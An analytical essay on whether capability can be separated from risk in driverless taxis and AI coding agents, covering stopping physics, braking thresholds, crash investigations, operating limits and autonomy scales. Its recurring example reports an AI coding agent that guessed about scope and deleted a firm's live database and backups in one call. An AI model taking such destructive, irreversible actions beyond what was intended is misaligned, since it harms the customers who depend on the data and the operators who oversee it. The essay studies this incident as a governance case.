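# Whether capability and risk can be separated in autonomous systems

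## What capability, autonomy and risk mean, and what separating them would require

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Self-driving cars are the best-known example. AI agents, a newer example, are AI models with tools that let them run code, send messages or change files. Both kinds of system can do useful work and cause damage, and the people who build and regulate them disagree about how closely capability and risk are linked. Some think the danger comes with the ability, so a society has to accept both or neither. Others think good engineering and sensible limits can remove most of the danger while leaving the ability in place.

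Two examples recur throughout. One is a driverless taxi that carries passengers across a city. The other is a coding agent that writes queries and repairs faults in a company's database and, with the right credentials, changes or deletes records. On April 24, 2026, a real agent of this kind deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, with a single call to the firm's cloud provider, Railway. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took nine seconds, and some rental companies then could not find the records of people arriving to pick up their cars.

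### The terms

Capability is what a system can do, whether or not anyone allows it to. The taxi's capability includes spotting a cyclist at dusk and braking in time. The agent's capability includes both writing a correct query and writing a command that wipes a storage volume.

Autonomy is how far people have set up a system to act without human involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision that developers can make without changing the system's capability. A very able agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a program that can only do sums has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day with nobody watching. The taxi has high autonomy because the passenger only picks a destination. The PocketOS agent also had high autonomy when it carried out the deletion, because nobody had to approve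 it.

Permission is the set of tools, data and actions that people have given a system access to. The taxi's permissions are the streets and hours in which it may carry passengers, and the agent's are its login keys and what they unlock. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a governance proposal from the robotics company Wybe Labs, describes capability as a property of the system and permission as a relation between the system and its setting. For example, the same robot may be allowed to work alone in a warehouse but not in a care home. Some texts, including the European Union's code of practice for AI models, use the word "affordance" for roughly the same thing as permission. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires developers to examine a model's affordances and propensities as sources of risk beyond its capabilities.

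A propensity, or tendency, is how likely a system is to act in a certain way when it is able to. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. Two equally skilled taxis may differ in how small a gap they will pull out into. Two agents may both be able to look up what a command does, but only one may do so. This distinction matters for diagnosis because some failures come from tendencies that distort a system's decisions and would persist however able the system became, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues.

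The PocketOS deletion had causes of several of these kinds. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports the agent's explanation that it met a credential mismatch, tried to fix it by deleting a volume, and guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. This suggests a tendency to guess, but a model's later explanation of an action is weak evidence of what caused it. The firm's founder, Jer Crane, put more weight on the systems around the agent. The access token worked across environments, which is a matter of permission. The backups were stored on the same volume as the live data, a choice unrelated to the agent, and this made the deletion very hard to undo.

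A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a moving car or write access to a live database. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) takes these definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a general guide for safety standards, which counts damage to property as harm alongside injury to people. Lost bookings fit this definition of harm if it is read a little loosely. Nolte and colleagues would broaden it to include violations of other values, such as mobility and legality.

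ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, counts a source of harm as a hazard only if malfunctioning behaviour causes it. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that this approach assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design. A taxi that works as designed would then pose no hazard by definition, which would settle whether its capability and risk can be separated without any evidence from the road. The broader definition leaves that question open, which is a good reason to prefer it.

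### The levels of driving automation

The best-known scale of autonomy is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, which sorts driving features by how they divide the work between the driver and the system. At Level 0 the driver does everything. A Level 1 feature handles steering or speed and a Level 2 feature handles both, while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 system, such as a driverless taxi, needs no such person because it can bring itself to a stable, lower-risk state. It operates only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. Level 5 removes those limits.

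In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note that the right amount of oversight for an AI agent depends on its autonomy. A program that follows a fixed workflow needs less checking than one that acts independently. Because their field has no standard way to grade autonomy, they adapt the SAE levels of driving automation to AI agents in general, and they profile a Waymo robotaxi alongside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 with tools. Feng and colleagues define their own five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user.

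Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, object in *Separating Capability from Permission* that scales of this sort often combine what a system can do and what it is allowed to do into a single progression. In a company the two routinely differ. For example, an employee may be able to sign a contract but still need a manager's approval.

It is debatable how far the complaint applies to J3016 itself. SAE International assigns levels by the manufacturer's design intent, not by measurement, and denies that a higher level is a better one. A system able to drive anywhere in the United States stays at Level 5 even if the law keeps it from crossing into Canada, so J3016 already separates level from legal permission. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) adds that Levels 3 and 4 differ in who is responsible for the fallback, not in driving skill. But a system can be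 responsible for the fallback only if it is able to perform it, and J3016 names that ability as the primary difference between the two levels. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 therefore does combine capability with responsibility. This causes more problems when the scale is applied to software agents, because an administrator can quickly change their permissions. The word "autonomous" has the same problem, and SAE International avoids it partly because robotics researchers long used it for systems with both the ability and the authority to decide for themselves.

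### From hazard to harm

Safety engineers describe how a vehicle comes to hurt someone as a chain of events, which Nolte and colleagues illustrate with a pedestrian. A collision is possible wherever cars and people share a street, but the hazard stays latent until a car behaves dangerously, say by failing to slow down, while a pedestrian is close by. Even then, the car may swerve or the pedestrian may jump back in time to prevent harm. If neither happens, the pedestrian is injured, and the injury can be slight or fatal.

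Four quantities describe the chain. H is how often the hazard source shows itself, E is the share of operating time in which people are exposed to it, C is the probability that someone or something brings the event under control, and S is the severity of the harm if nothing does. Risk is a function of all four:

R = f(H, E, C, S)

Risk rises with H, E and S and falls as C rises. If the factors are independent, the simplest formula is R = H × E × (1 − C) × S. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a taxi brakes too late once in 10,000 hours of driving, that a pedestrian is in its path 2% of the time, and that the pedestrian gets out of the way nine times out of ten. The result is one injury in five million hours. In this example, moving the taxi to streets where a pedestrian is in its path half as often would halve the risk without any change to the software. In practice the factors are not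 independent, since a crowded street raises exposure and also makes the driving harder.

The chain comes from vehicles, but it fits the database agent fairly well. The hazard source is a destructive command. Exposure is how long the agent has access to data that customers depend on. Control is whatever can still stop or reverse the command, such as a confirmation prompt or a separate backup, and severity is how much is lost. At PocketOS, the cloud provider's interface did not require confirmation, and the command deleted the newer backups along with the data. A three-month-old copy limited the severity. Staff used it, along with payment histories and emails, to begin rebuilding bookings.

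Capability affects this chain at several points, and not always in the same direction. Better perception and planning lower H. ISO 21448, the companion standard for harm that occurs without any hardware or software fault, calls a lack of them a "performance insufficiency", meaning that the vehicle has too little technical capability for the conditions in which it is supposed to operate.

Capability also affects controllability (C), more so in a driverless taxi than in an ordinary car. Both ISO standards define controllability by the timely reactions of the people involved (*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, 2023), and in an ordinary car the most important of these people is the driver, whom the taxi lacks. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues propose replacing the driver's reactions with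 two measurable things: whether the vehicle can hand over to its own fallback system in the time available, and how well pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can anticipate what it will do. C would then depend partly on the vehicle's capability, because the vehicle would have to hand over promptly and reliably.

Capability can raise risk through the other two factors. A taxi that can cope with a busy city centre will probably be sent there, which raises E. An agent that can operate many systems can also damage many of them, which raises S. Whether a more capable system is riskier depends on which factor changes most, so nobody can work it out from the definitions alone.

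### Three meanings of "built in"

Someone who claims that risk is built into a capability may mean any of three things.

They may mean that using the capability exposes people to harm. A taxi cannot take anyone across town without moving a heavy object at speed past other people, however well it drives.

They may mean that harm occurs when a system isn't capable enough. For example, a self-driving taxi would be dangerous because it fails to detect a cyclist, and the remedy would be to make the taxi more capable.

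Or they may mean that harm grows as the capability grows. Eide and Holt assert a version of this: a more capable system can cause more harm if it lacks proper authorisation. Their supporting examples, however, compare a robot under remote control with robots that work unobserved for long periods. Those robots differ in autonomy, and the comparison says little about what extra capability would do with autonomy held fixed. (Wybe Labs also proposes the certification scheme that the argument supports.)

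None of these claims implies another. If a child runs out from between parked cars, inside the taxi's stopping distance, the taxi may do everything right and still hit the child. Its use exposes someone to harm even though it lacks no skill, and nothing suggests that a more skilful taxi would do worse. An agent that can only read the database and report corrupted records hurts nobody when it works correctly, but if it misses a record, a customer may get a wrong bill. That harm comes purely from the agent's failure. It could still grow with capability if staff came to trust the improving agent and stopped checking for themselves, so that a rare miss went uncorrected for months. When a thief with stolen credentials tells a coding agent to copy out the customer list, the agent does a great deal of damage if it is competent and none if it is not, so harm grows with skill without any shortfall.

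The remedies also differ. If use itself exposes people to harm, an operator can limit where and when the system runs. If the system causes harm because it isn't capable enough, making it more capable helps. If harm grows with capability, the remaining options are to restrict who can direct the system, what it can reach, or what it can do.

### What separation would require

To separate capability from risk in practice, someone must be able to change the risk without changing the capability, and to measure each independently.

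Locking an autonomous taxi in a garage removes the danger it poses without changing how well it can drive, but the taxi then does no useful work. A worthwhile separation must keep most of that work intact, which is harder. Nolte and colleagues make this point about overly cautious driving, which reduces risk but also reduces mobility, the thing people wanted from the car. An account of any limit must therefore include how much useful work the limit prevents.

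Zheng and colleagues describe a working attempt to separate capability from autonomy in software. One of ExxonMobil's agents finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. The company rates its capability at the fourth of five levels, enough to pursue a goal through many steps unsupervised. But it runs the agent at the third level of permitted autonomy, where a person supervises and approves consequential actions, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data downstream. The company could restrict the agent further, to giving advice only, without reassessing its capability. A second system, which advises engineers on oil wells, also runs one level below its ability, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. These cases show that an organisation can set permission separately from capability, but Zheng and colleagues give no error or incident rates for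 the different settings, so it is unclear how much risk the lower setting removes.

The adjustment to autonomy is also mainly downwards. In the ExxonMobil scheme, capability sets the maximum permitted autonomy, so a company may give an agent less autonomy than its capability allows, but not more. Feng and colleagues are less strict, and accept that a less capable agent can act alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

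Feng and colleagues argue that if autonomy is a separate design decision, evaluators should measure it separately, but current practice relies mainly on capability benchmarks. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find a similar gap in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a prominent set of nine benchmarks that tests specific skills such as competitive programming rather than broader properties such as autonomy. Researchers have started to measure tendencies as well. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* offers a method in which an evaluator uses instructions to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3 for a given trait and then scores its responses. A capability score alone would have given PocketOS little warning. Jacobs describes its agent as one of the best on the market, and a benchmark would not have shown what the agent's token could access or where the backups were stored.

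## Why a moving car carries risk however well it is driven

ExxonMobil could cut its drilling agent's permissions without reducing the agent's ability. An administrator can block a database agent's deletions and still allow queries, because the useful and destructive acts are mostly different commands. The operator of a driverless taxi has much less room to restrict it this way, because the same motion that carries passengers can also hit people. This is the best argument for treating the risk as part of the capability, and it would hold even if the taxi never made a mistake.

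### Speed, distance and injury

A moving car has kinetic energy of ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. A two-tonne car has about 190 kilojoules at 50 km/h and four times as much at 100 km/h, because energy grows with the square of speed. The brakes must remove all of that energy before the car stops. The distance it needs is

d = vt + v²/2a

where t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. Take a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and firm braking at 7 m/s². From 50 km/h the car covers 7 m before the brakes act and 14 m while they slow it, about 21 m in all. From 100 km/h the two distances are 14 m and 55 m, a total of about 69 m.

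A better driver can shorten the distance the car travels before it starts braking. But even a computer that reacted instantly would need 14 m to stop from 50 km/h at a deceleration of about 7 m/s², and tyre grip limits how much harder the car could brake. If someone steps out within that distance and there is no room to steer around them, the car will hit them.

Modest differences in travel speed have large effects on impact speed. Suppose a person appears at exactly the distance in which a car doing 50 km/h can stop. A car doing 60 km/h, with the same brakes and reactions, hits the person at about 37 km/h. A car doing 100 km/h has barely started to brake when it hits them at more than 90 km/h.

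Two papers have estimated how likely such impacts are to injure or kill pedestrians. *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (Hussain, Feng and colleagues, 2019) pooled earlier studies, 15 of which covered deaths among some 36,000 pedestrians. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) analysed 202 recent American crashes.

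| Chance that the pedestrian dies | Impact speed, Hussain and colleagues | Impact speed, Monfort and Mueller |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 50% | 59 km/h | 68 km/h |
| 75% | 69 km/h | 77 km/h |
| 90% | 80 km/h | 86 km/h |

Sampling probably explains part of the gap. Crash databases overrepresent severe crashes, which makes impacts look deadlier than they are. Monfort and Mueller reweighted their cases to match national figures, whereas most of the studies Hussain and colleagues pooled made no such correction. The American sample is small, though, and excludes everyone under 16. The two curves are much closer in steepness, with each extra km/h raising the odds of death by 11% in one and 13% in the other.

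Serious injuries begin at lower speeds, with the risk reaching 10% at only 24 km/h in the American data. The risk also depends on the vehicle's shape. As impact speed rises from 24 to 56 km/h, the risk of serious injury goes from 9% to 52% for a car of median height and from 11% to 91% for a median pickup truck. Weight matters little because even a small car vastly outweighs a person, according to *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) from IIHS, a road safety institute funded by American insurers. A taxi company can therefore make some crashes less severe by buying cars with low fronts, without changing how well they drive or where they go, but this doesn't eliminate the hazard.

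### Why the car has no neutral action

A car at 50 km/h travels 14 m every second, so it moves closer to whatever is ahead while its software waits for more information. By contrast, a coding agent that does not know whether a storage volume belongs to the test environment can stop and ask, and usually nothing gets worse while it waits.

*Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) defines the time-to-brake threshold as the last moment at which braking can still avoid the crash. Some emergency braking systems wait even longer before braking, because the driver could still steer away. A driverless taxi has no driver, so its software must choose between braking and steering, often in a fraction of a second.

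Braking can be the wrong choice. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, investigated sudden stops by Zoox's driverless robotaxis. Its *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions partly to the cars. Three of the collisions injured someone, and all four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or pedestrian. In its recall notice, Zoox acknowledged that its software may have "reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard". It fixed the problem with a software update.

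Stopping halfway through a manoeuvre can be worse than finishing it. In June 2022 a robotaxi from the company Cruise began a feasible left turn across oncoming traffic. Its software then wrongly predicted that an approaching Prius would turn, and the robotaxi braked to a halt in the middle of the intersection. The Prius hit it, and passengers in both cars were hurt. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former senior safety adviser to NHTSA, describes this crash and also reports that stalled robotaxis have blocked intersections and kept out emergency vehicles. In one case about 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the company's operations centre and trapped another driver among them. Stopping is often still the best fallback, but it transfers some of the risk to other people.

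### The detection trade-off

Braking and carrying on can both hurt someone, so engineers have to decide how strong the evidence of an obstacle must be before the car brakes. Sensor data cannot establish with certainty that a person is ahead, so software typically turns it into a score, and the car brakes when the score passes a threshold. If the threshold is low, the car stops for shadows and parked vehicles, and if it is high, the car fails to stop for some people. With the same sensors and software, moving the threshold generally reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

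*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) reports recall and precision for a system that uses a camera to check what a radar has detected. Recall is the share of real obstacles that the system responds to, and precision is the share of its responses that concern a real obstacle. Across 317 cases, at the threshold its developers chose, recall was 99.4% and precision 66.4%, so about one confirmation in three was false. In the evening the system caught every obstacle, but precision fell to 26.9% because street lights and reflective surfaces caused false confirmations. A threshold about three times higher gave a better statistical balance between the two measures, but the developers kept the lower one, which makes sense if missing a person is much worse than stopping unnecessarily.

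Other designers have made this trade-off very differently. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes an entry in a simulated driving contest. An early version of its braking rule reacted at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions, but it also braked falsely in 29 of 46 runs that had no collision. Most of the false alarms came from cars parked along the kerb, because the boxes the software drew around them extended into the planned path. Such mistakes had little effect on the contest score, because the contest did not penalise a car that another vehicle hit from behind and gave no credit for progress beyond 80% of the reference distance. The Zoox collisions suggest that false braking has worse consequences on real roads.

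*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) takes the opposite approach, presenting a last-resort brake that usually waits for several consecutive sensor scans to agree before acting. In trials with an object crossing the car's path, it braked needlessly in 1.12% of the cases that called for no braking. The trade-off was that it braked in only 26,276 of the 34,663 cases where braking could have prevented a collision, or 76%. The brake's designers expect the main driving software to handle most of the rest.

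Even a 1.12% false alarm rate may be too high, since nearly all encounters on a street are harmless. If a taxi met 100 such situations a day (an invented figure), it would make about one needless emergency stop daily, and a fleet of 3,000 taxis would make more than 3,000 a day.

Counting errors also hides how much each one matters. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores an error by the braking or steering it would require, or by the disruption it would cause. In one scene, software missed a vehicle directly ahead. Avoiding it by braking alone would have required a deceleration of 10 m/s² or more, which is more than most cars can manage, but a gentle lane change would have been enough. In the same scene, a phantom object that called for only moderate braking ranked as the most disruptive false detection because it lasted for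 24 frames. The right threshold for treating an error as serious therefore depends on what else the car can do and how long the error lasts, which a single accuracy figure doesn't measure.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its driving software killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m away. The SUV was travelling at 71 km/h and, by the stopping formula above, needed about 38 m to stop.

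The software used up most of this margin because it kept reclassifying her. It classed her as a vehicle when radar first detected her, then as an unknown object when the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, registered her 5.2 seconds before impact. At 4.2 seconds it classed her as a vehicle again, then alternated several times between vehicle and unknown object. It switched to bicycle at 2.6 seconds, unknown object at 1.5 seconds and bicycle again at 1.2 seconds.

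Each reclassification was harmful because the software then discarded the object's tracking history. Without a history, it generally treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to estimate her direction, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane with the traffic. It did not recognise that she was fully in the SUV's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found a similar weakness in highway simulations. When the car ahead disappeared from the system's view for more than 0.4 seconds, the controller treated it as a new object when it reappeared. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision.

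In Tempe, Uber's software then suppressed emergency braking for another second while it rechecked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over. Uber added this delay because it feared that the software, which was still in development, would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. After that second, the software would brake hard only if braking at 7 m/s² or less could still prevent the collision. That was no longer possible, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The SUV hit the pedestrian at about 63 km/h.

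If the brakes had slowed the car at 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the emergency, the car would have hit her at 28 km/h, by a rough calculation. On the curve from Hussain and colleagues, that would have cut her risk of death from more than 50% to less than 5%. Even without the delay, the software could not have braked that hard immediately, because it also limited how quickly braking could build up. At the highest rate it allowed, reaching 7 m/s² took 1.4 seconds.

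The delay worked like a detection threshold, because a hazard had to persist before the car would brake. But the crash is poor evidence that such deaths are unavoidable. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because its radars and Volvo's might interfere with each other. In simulations that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and it criticised Uber's safety management.

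Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassification. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company saw no rise in false alarms in tests at up to 40 km/h. Uber also replayed the sensor data from the crash through the newer software, which would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is the company's own account, and the problem is easier at low speeds because the car has more time to confirm a hazard. Still, it suggests that better perception can help a car miss fewer people without making more false stops, which moving a threshold cannot do.

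### Harm with no broken part

The SUV's driving system reported no sensor or system failure on the trip. ISO 21448 calls the underlying problem in such cases a functional insufficiency. Nolte and colleagues explain that the term covers both the performance insufficiencies described earlier and specification insufficiencies, where the design requirements are incomplete or wrong.

The Tempe crash involved both a gap in the specification and a shortfall in performance. Uber's specification did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to expect them and its vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times. The shortfall in performance was the software's failure to recognise a person pushing a bicycle on a lit road.

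Engineers can fix both kinds of problem once they know about them. But to eliminate the risk, they would have to find every gap before it hurt someone, and no specification can list everything that might happen on a public street.

### What caution costs

Nolte and colleagues conclude from this limit that the risk cannot be zero. Developers could guard against unforeseen events by making the car drive very cautiously everywhere, but that would reduce its mobility. A useful car must therefore run some risk, which its developers can reduce to a tolerable level but never eliminate. What counts as tolerable is largely a legal and social question. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) adds that systems face the uncertainty of an open world whether they use machine learning or conventional rules.

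By the stopping formula, with the same reaction time and braking as before, a car that had to be able to stop for anyone who might step out 5 m ahead could go no faster than 20 km/h. A 5 km trip would take 15 minutes, compared with 6 minutes at a steady 50 km/h. If the person might appear 2 m ahead, the limit would be about 10 km/h and the trip would take half an hour. On a street lined with parked cars, someone could step out even closer than that.

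It follows from this argument that some risk will remain in any useful car, but not that the risk must be large. The first steps towards caution can require fairly little loss of mobility. IIHS estimates that cutting crash speeds from 30 to 25 mph (48 to 40 km/h) lowers the risk of serious injury from 50% to 32%. If crash speeds fell in line with travel speeds, a journey at the lower speed would take 20% longer. Going from 20 to 15 mph would make the journey 33% longer and reduce the risk by only about 8 percentage points. The argument also does not account for cases in which caution makes a car less safe. The Zoox cars became more dangerous because they braked too cautiously, so their developers could improve safety and mobility together.

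### Does a more skilful driver escape the problem?

An obvious objection to treating the danger of driving as part of the ability to drive is that good drivers hurt fewer people per kilometre than bad ones. If the same is true of software, more capability means less risk.

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said the taxi braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before it hit the child, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026). Waymo also modeled a fully attentive human driver in the same position and estimated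 an impact speed of about 23 km/h. At that speed, the car would have had more than five times as much energy as it had at the taxi's reported impact speed.

It is harder to say how much safer this made the child. *HABIT* (2025), a benchmark that tests driving software around pedestrians, uses a formula that puts the probability of serious injury at about 20% at 23 km/h and 8% at 10 km/h. But the formula also gives 4% at a standstill, so its low-speed figures are rough at best. The comparison with a human driver also comes from Waymo itself, but it suggests that quicker reactions made an unavoidable collision less severe.

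Whether the collision was unavoidable depends on the moment at which the analysis starts. Waymo's comparison starts with the taxi already at 27 km/h. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens an investigation into whether that speed was appropriate, given the children, the crossing guard and the double-parked vehicles nearby. By a rough estimate, using the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, the taxi would have been about 7 m from the child when it detected the danger, and from 20 km/h it could have stopped in 5 m. The word "skill" tends to cover both reacting quickly, which is a capability, and slowing down near a school before anyone appears, which is a tendency. An operator can change that tendency without making the car any better at detecting children.

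The reply therefore refutes the claim that harm must grow with capability, at least for a given trip at a given speed, but not the claim that using the capability exposes people to harm. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated systems that still need a driver on call, also allows for some risk. Nolte and colleagues point out that, under the regulation, such systems are expected to prevent only some of the collisions that a competent human could not.

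A lower risk per kilometre does not guarantee fewer injuries overall. If driverless taxis halved the risk per kilometre but were so cheap and convenient that people travelled twice as far, the number of people hurt would stay the same.

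## Operating limits, fallback manoeuvres and independent safety checks in cars

A driverless taxi company can reduce the risk its cars pose without better driving software. It can keep the cars off certain roads, program them to stop when something goes wrong, or install a simple check that overrules dangerous commands. None of these measures is meant to make a car better at recognising a cyclist or judging a gap, so any risk they remove is separable from driving skill. But each measure also prevents some useful driving, and some of them still depend on the car's skill.

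### Keeping cars off certain roads

An operational design domain can be very narrow. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Staying on motorways reduces exposure by avoiding most junctions and pedestrians, and the speed cap reduces severity by ruling out the fastest impacts.

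*Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (Waymo, 2025) announced Waymo's first freeway rides for the public, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame on November 5. Another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

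Waymo then paused all driverless freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Service on city streets continued, at more than half a million rides a week. The pause kept driverless cars away from freeway work crews, eliminating exposure to that hazard without changing how well the cars drove.

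Improving the skill has proved harder. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May. Six times they drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix. The other seven were in the Bay Area on a single day, when cars drove between the cones because the software did not recognise the construction zone or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. In June it updated the software to recognise construction zones better and to slow down when the car might be in one, and it began returning to freeways on June 25. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes 11 more times between October 1 and November 9, without a collision or injury.

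The update may have helped despite those 11 incidents. Waymo expanded its California service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, so its cars may have passed many more construction zones in the autumn. But the DMV called the remaining risk an imminent hazard, and only a limit could remove it immediately. Waymo has had similar trouble with school buses. NHTSA is investigating cars that passed stopped buses with flashing red lights, and most of the violations happened after the company said it had installed a fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

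### Knowing when a limit applies

An operating limit works only if the car or its operator can tell when it applies. Route-planning software can avoid freeways using the map alone, but maps often omit temporary lane closures. To avoid those, a car must recognise cones, signs and construction vehicles, which Waymo's cars had trouble doing.

Waymo first tried a narrower limit that would have kept more of its freeway service running. On November 6 it changed the conditions in which its cars could operate, to make them less likely to enter closed freeway lanes, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which draws on the recall filing. Three more cars drove into coned-off construction areas on November 9, and Waymo added restrictions over the next two days.

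Weather limits are also hard to apply precisely. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit, slowed down and kept going. The same day, the company used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. It applied this limit to all 3,791 affected cars at once, before it had a permanent fix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In May it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

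On November 18 Waymo tracked a storm approaching the Bay Area and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Waymo then suspended the service. A forecast of heavy rain does not show which junctions will flood, so an operator can either stop all its cars whenever heavy rain is likely and lose many safe trips, or wait for the first reports of flooding and strand some cars.

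In all these cases, a broader limit depended less on the car's skill but prevented more useful driving. The loss can be large on long trips. *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service* (Lee, 2025) describes a 2023 race across the Phoenix area. A Tesla took the freeway and covered 21 miles (34 km) in about 26 minutes, while a Waymo, which had to avoid freeways, took nearly 55. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that freeways cut ride times in the Bay Area by as much as 50%, so keeping a car off them could double the time some journeys take.

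A freeway ban also moves some of the risk to other roads, where a passenger who still makes the trip spends longer among junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. Crash rates are typically lower on highways, although crashes at city speeds tend to be less severe (Jacobs, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). The net effect depends on how many passengers accept the slower route and how many stay at home or find another driver.

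Sometimes a limit leaves a car with no permitted route. In April 2024 a Waymo returning to its San Francisco depot came to a closed road. Its only other route was the freeway, where the company's cars then needed a human driver. The car pulled over inside the coned-off area, and other cars followed it in, some with human drivers and some without. The mistake trapped six Waymos on a freeway ramp, and staff took up to half an hour to clear them, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024).

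### Stopping when something goes wrong

A car that cannot continue needs a fallback manoeuvre to reach a stable, stopped state, which SAE International calls a minimal risk condition. Stopping in the lane requires little more than working brakes, but it leaves the car where others may hit it. Pulling over moves the car out of the way but also requires finding a free space and detecting what is around and underneath the car.

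In October 2023 a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, then stopped. It should have stayed still, but it tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet (6 m), according to Quartz. Cruise said in its recall notice that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact.

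Moving out of traffic is often sensible after a side impact, but with a person under the car, the only safe action was to stay still, which takes no driving skill. The car made the wrong choice because it had misperceived the crash. A simpler rule to stay put after any collision would have prevented the dragging, and the car could have followed it without knowing what it had hit. But that rule would also leave cars blocking lanes even after minor collisions, sometimes in front of fast traffic. As with closed lanes, a rule that needs less perception makes the car less useful.

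After the crash, Cruise also lost its permits in California, stopped testing across the country and eventually ceased operations. The manoeuvre was only part of the reason. State and federal agencies found that the company had not been forthcoming about the dragging, according to CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024).

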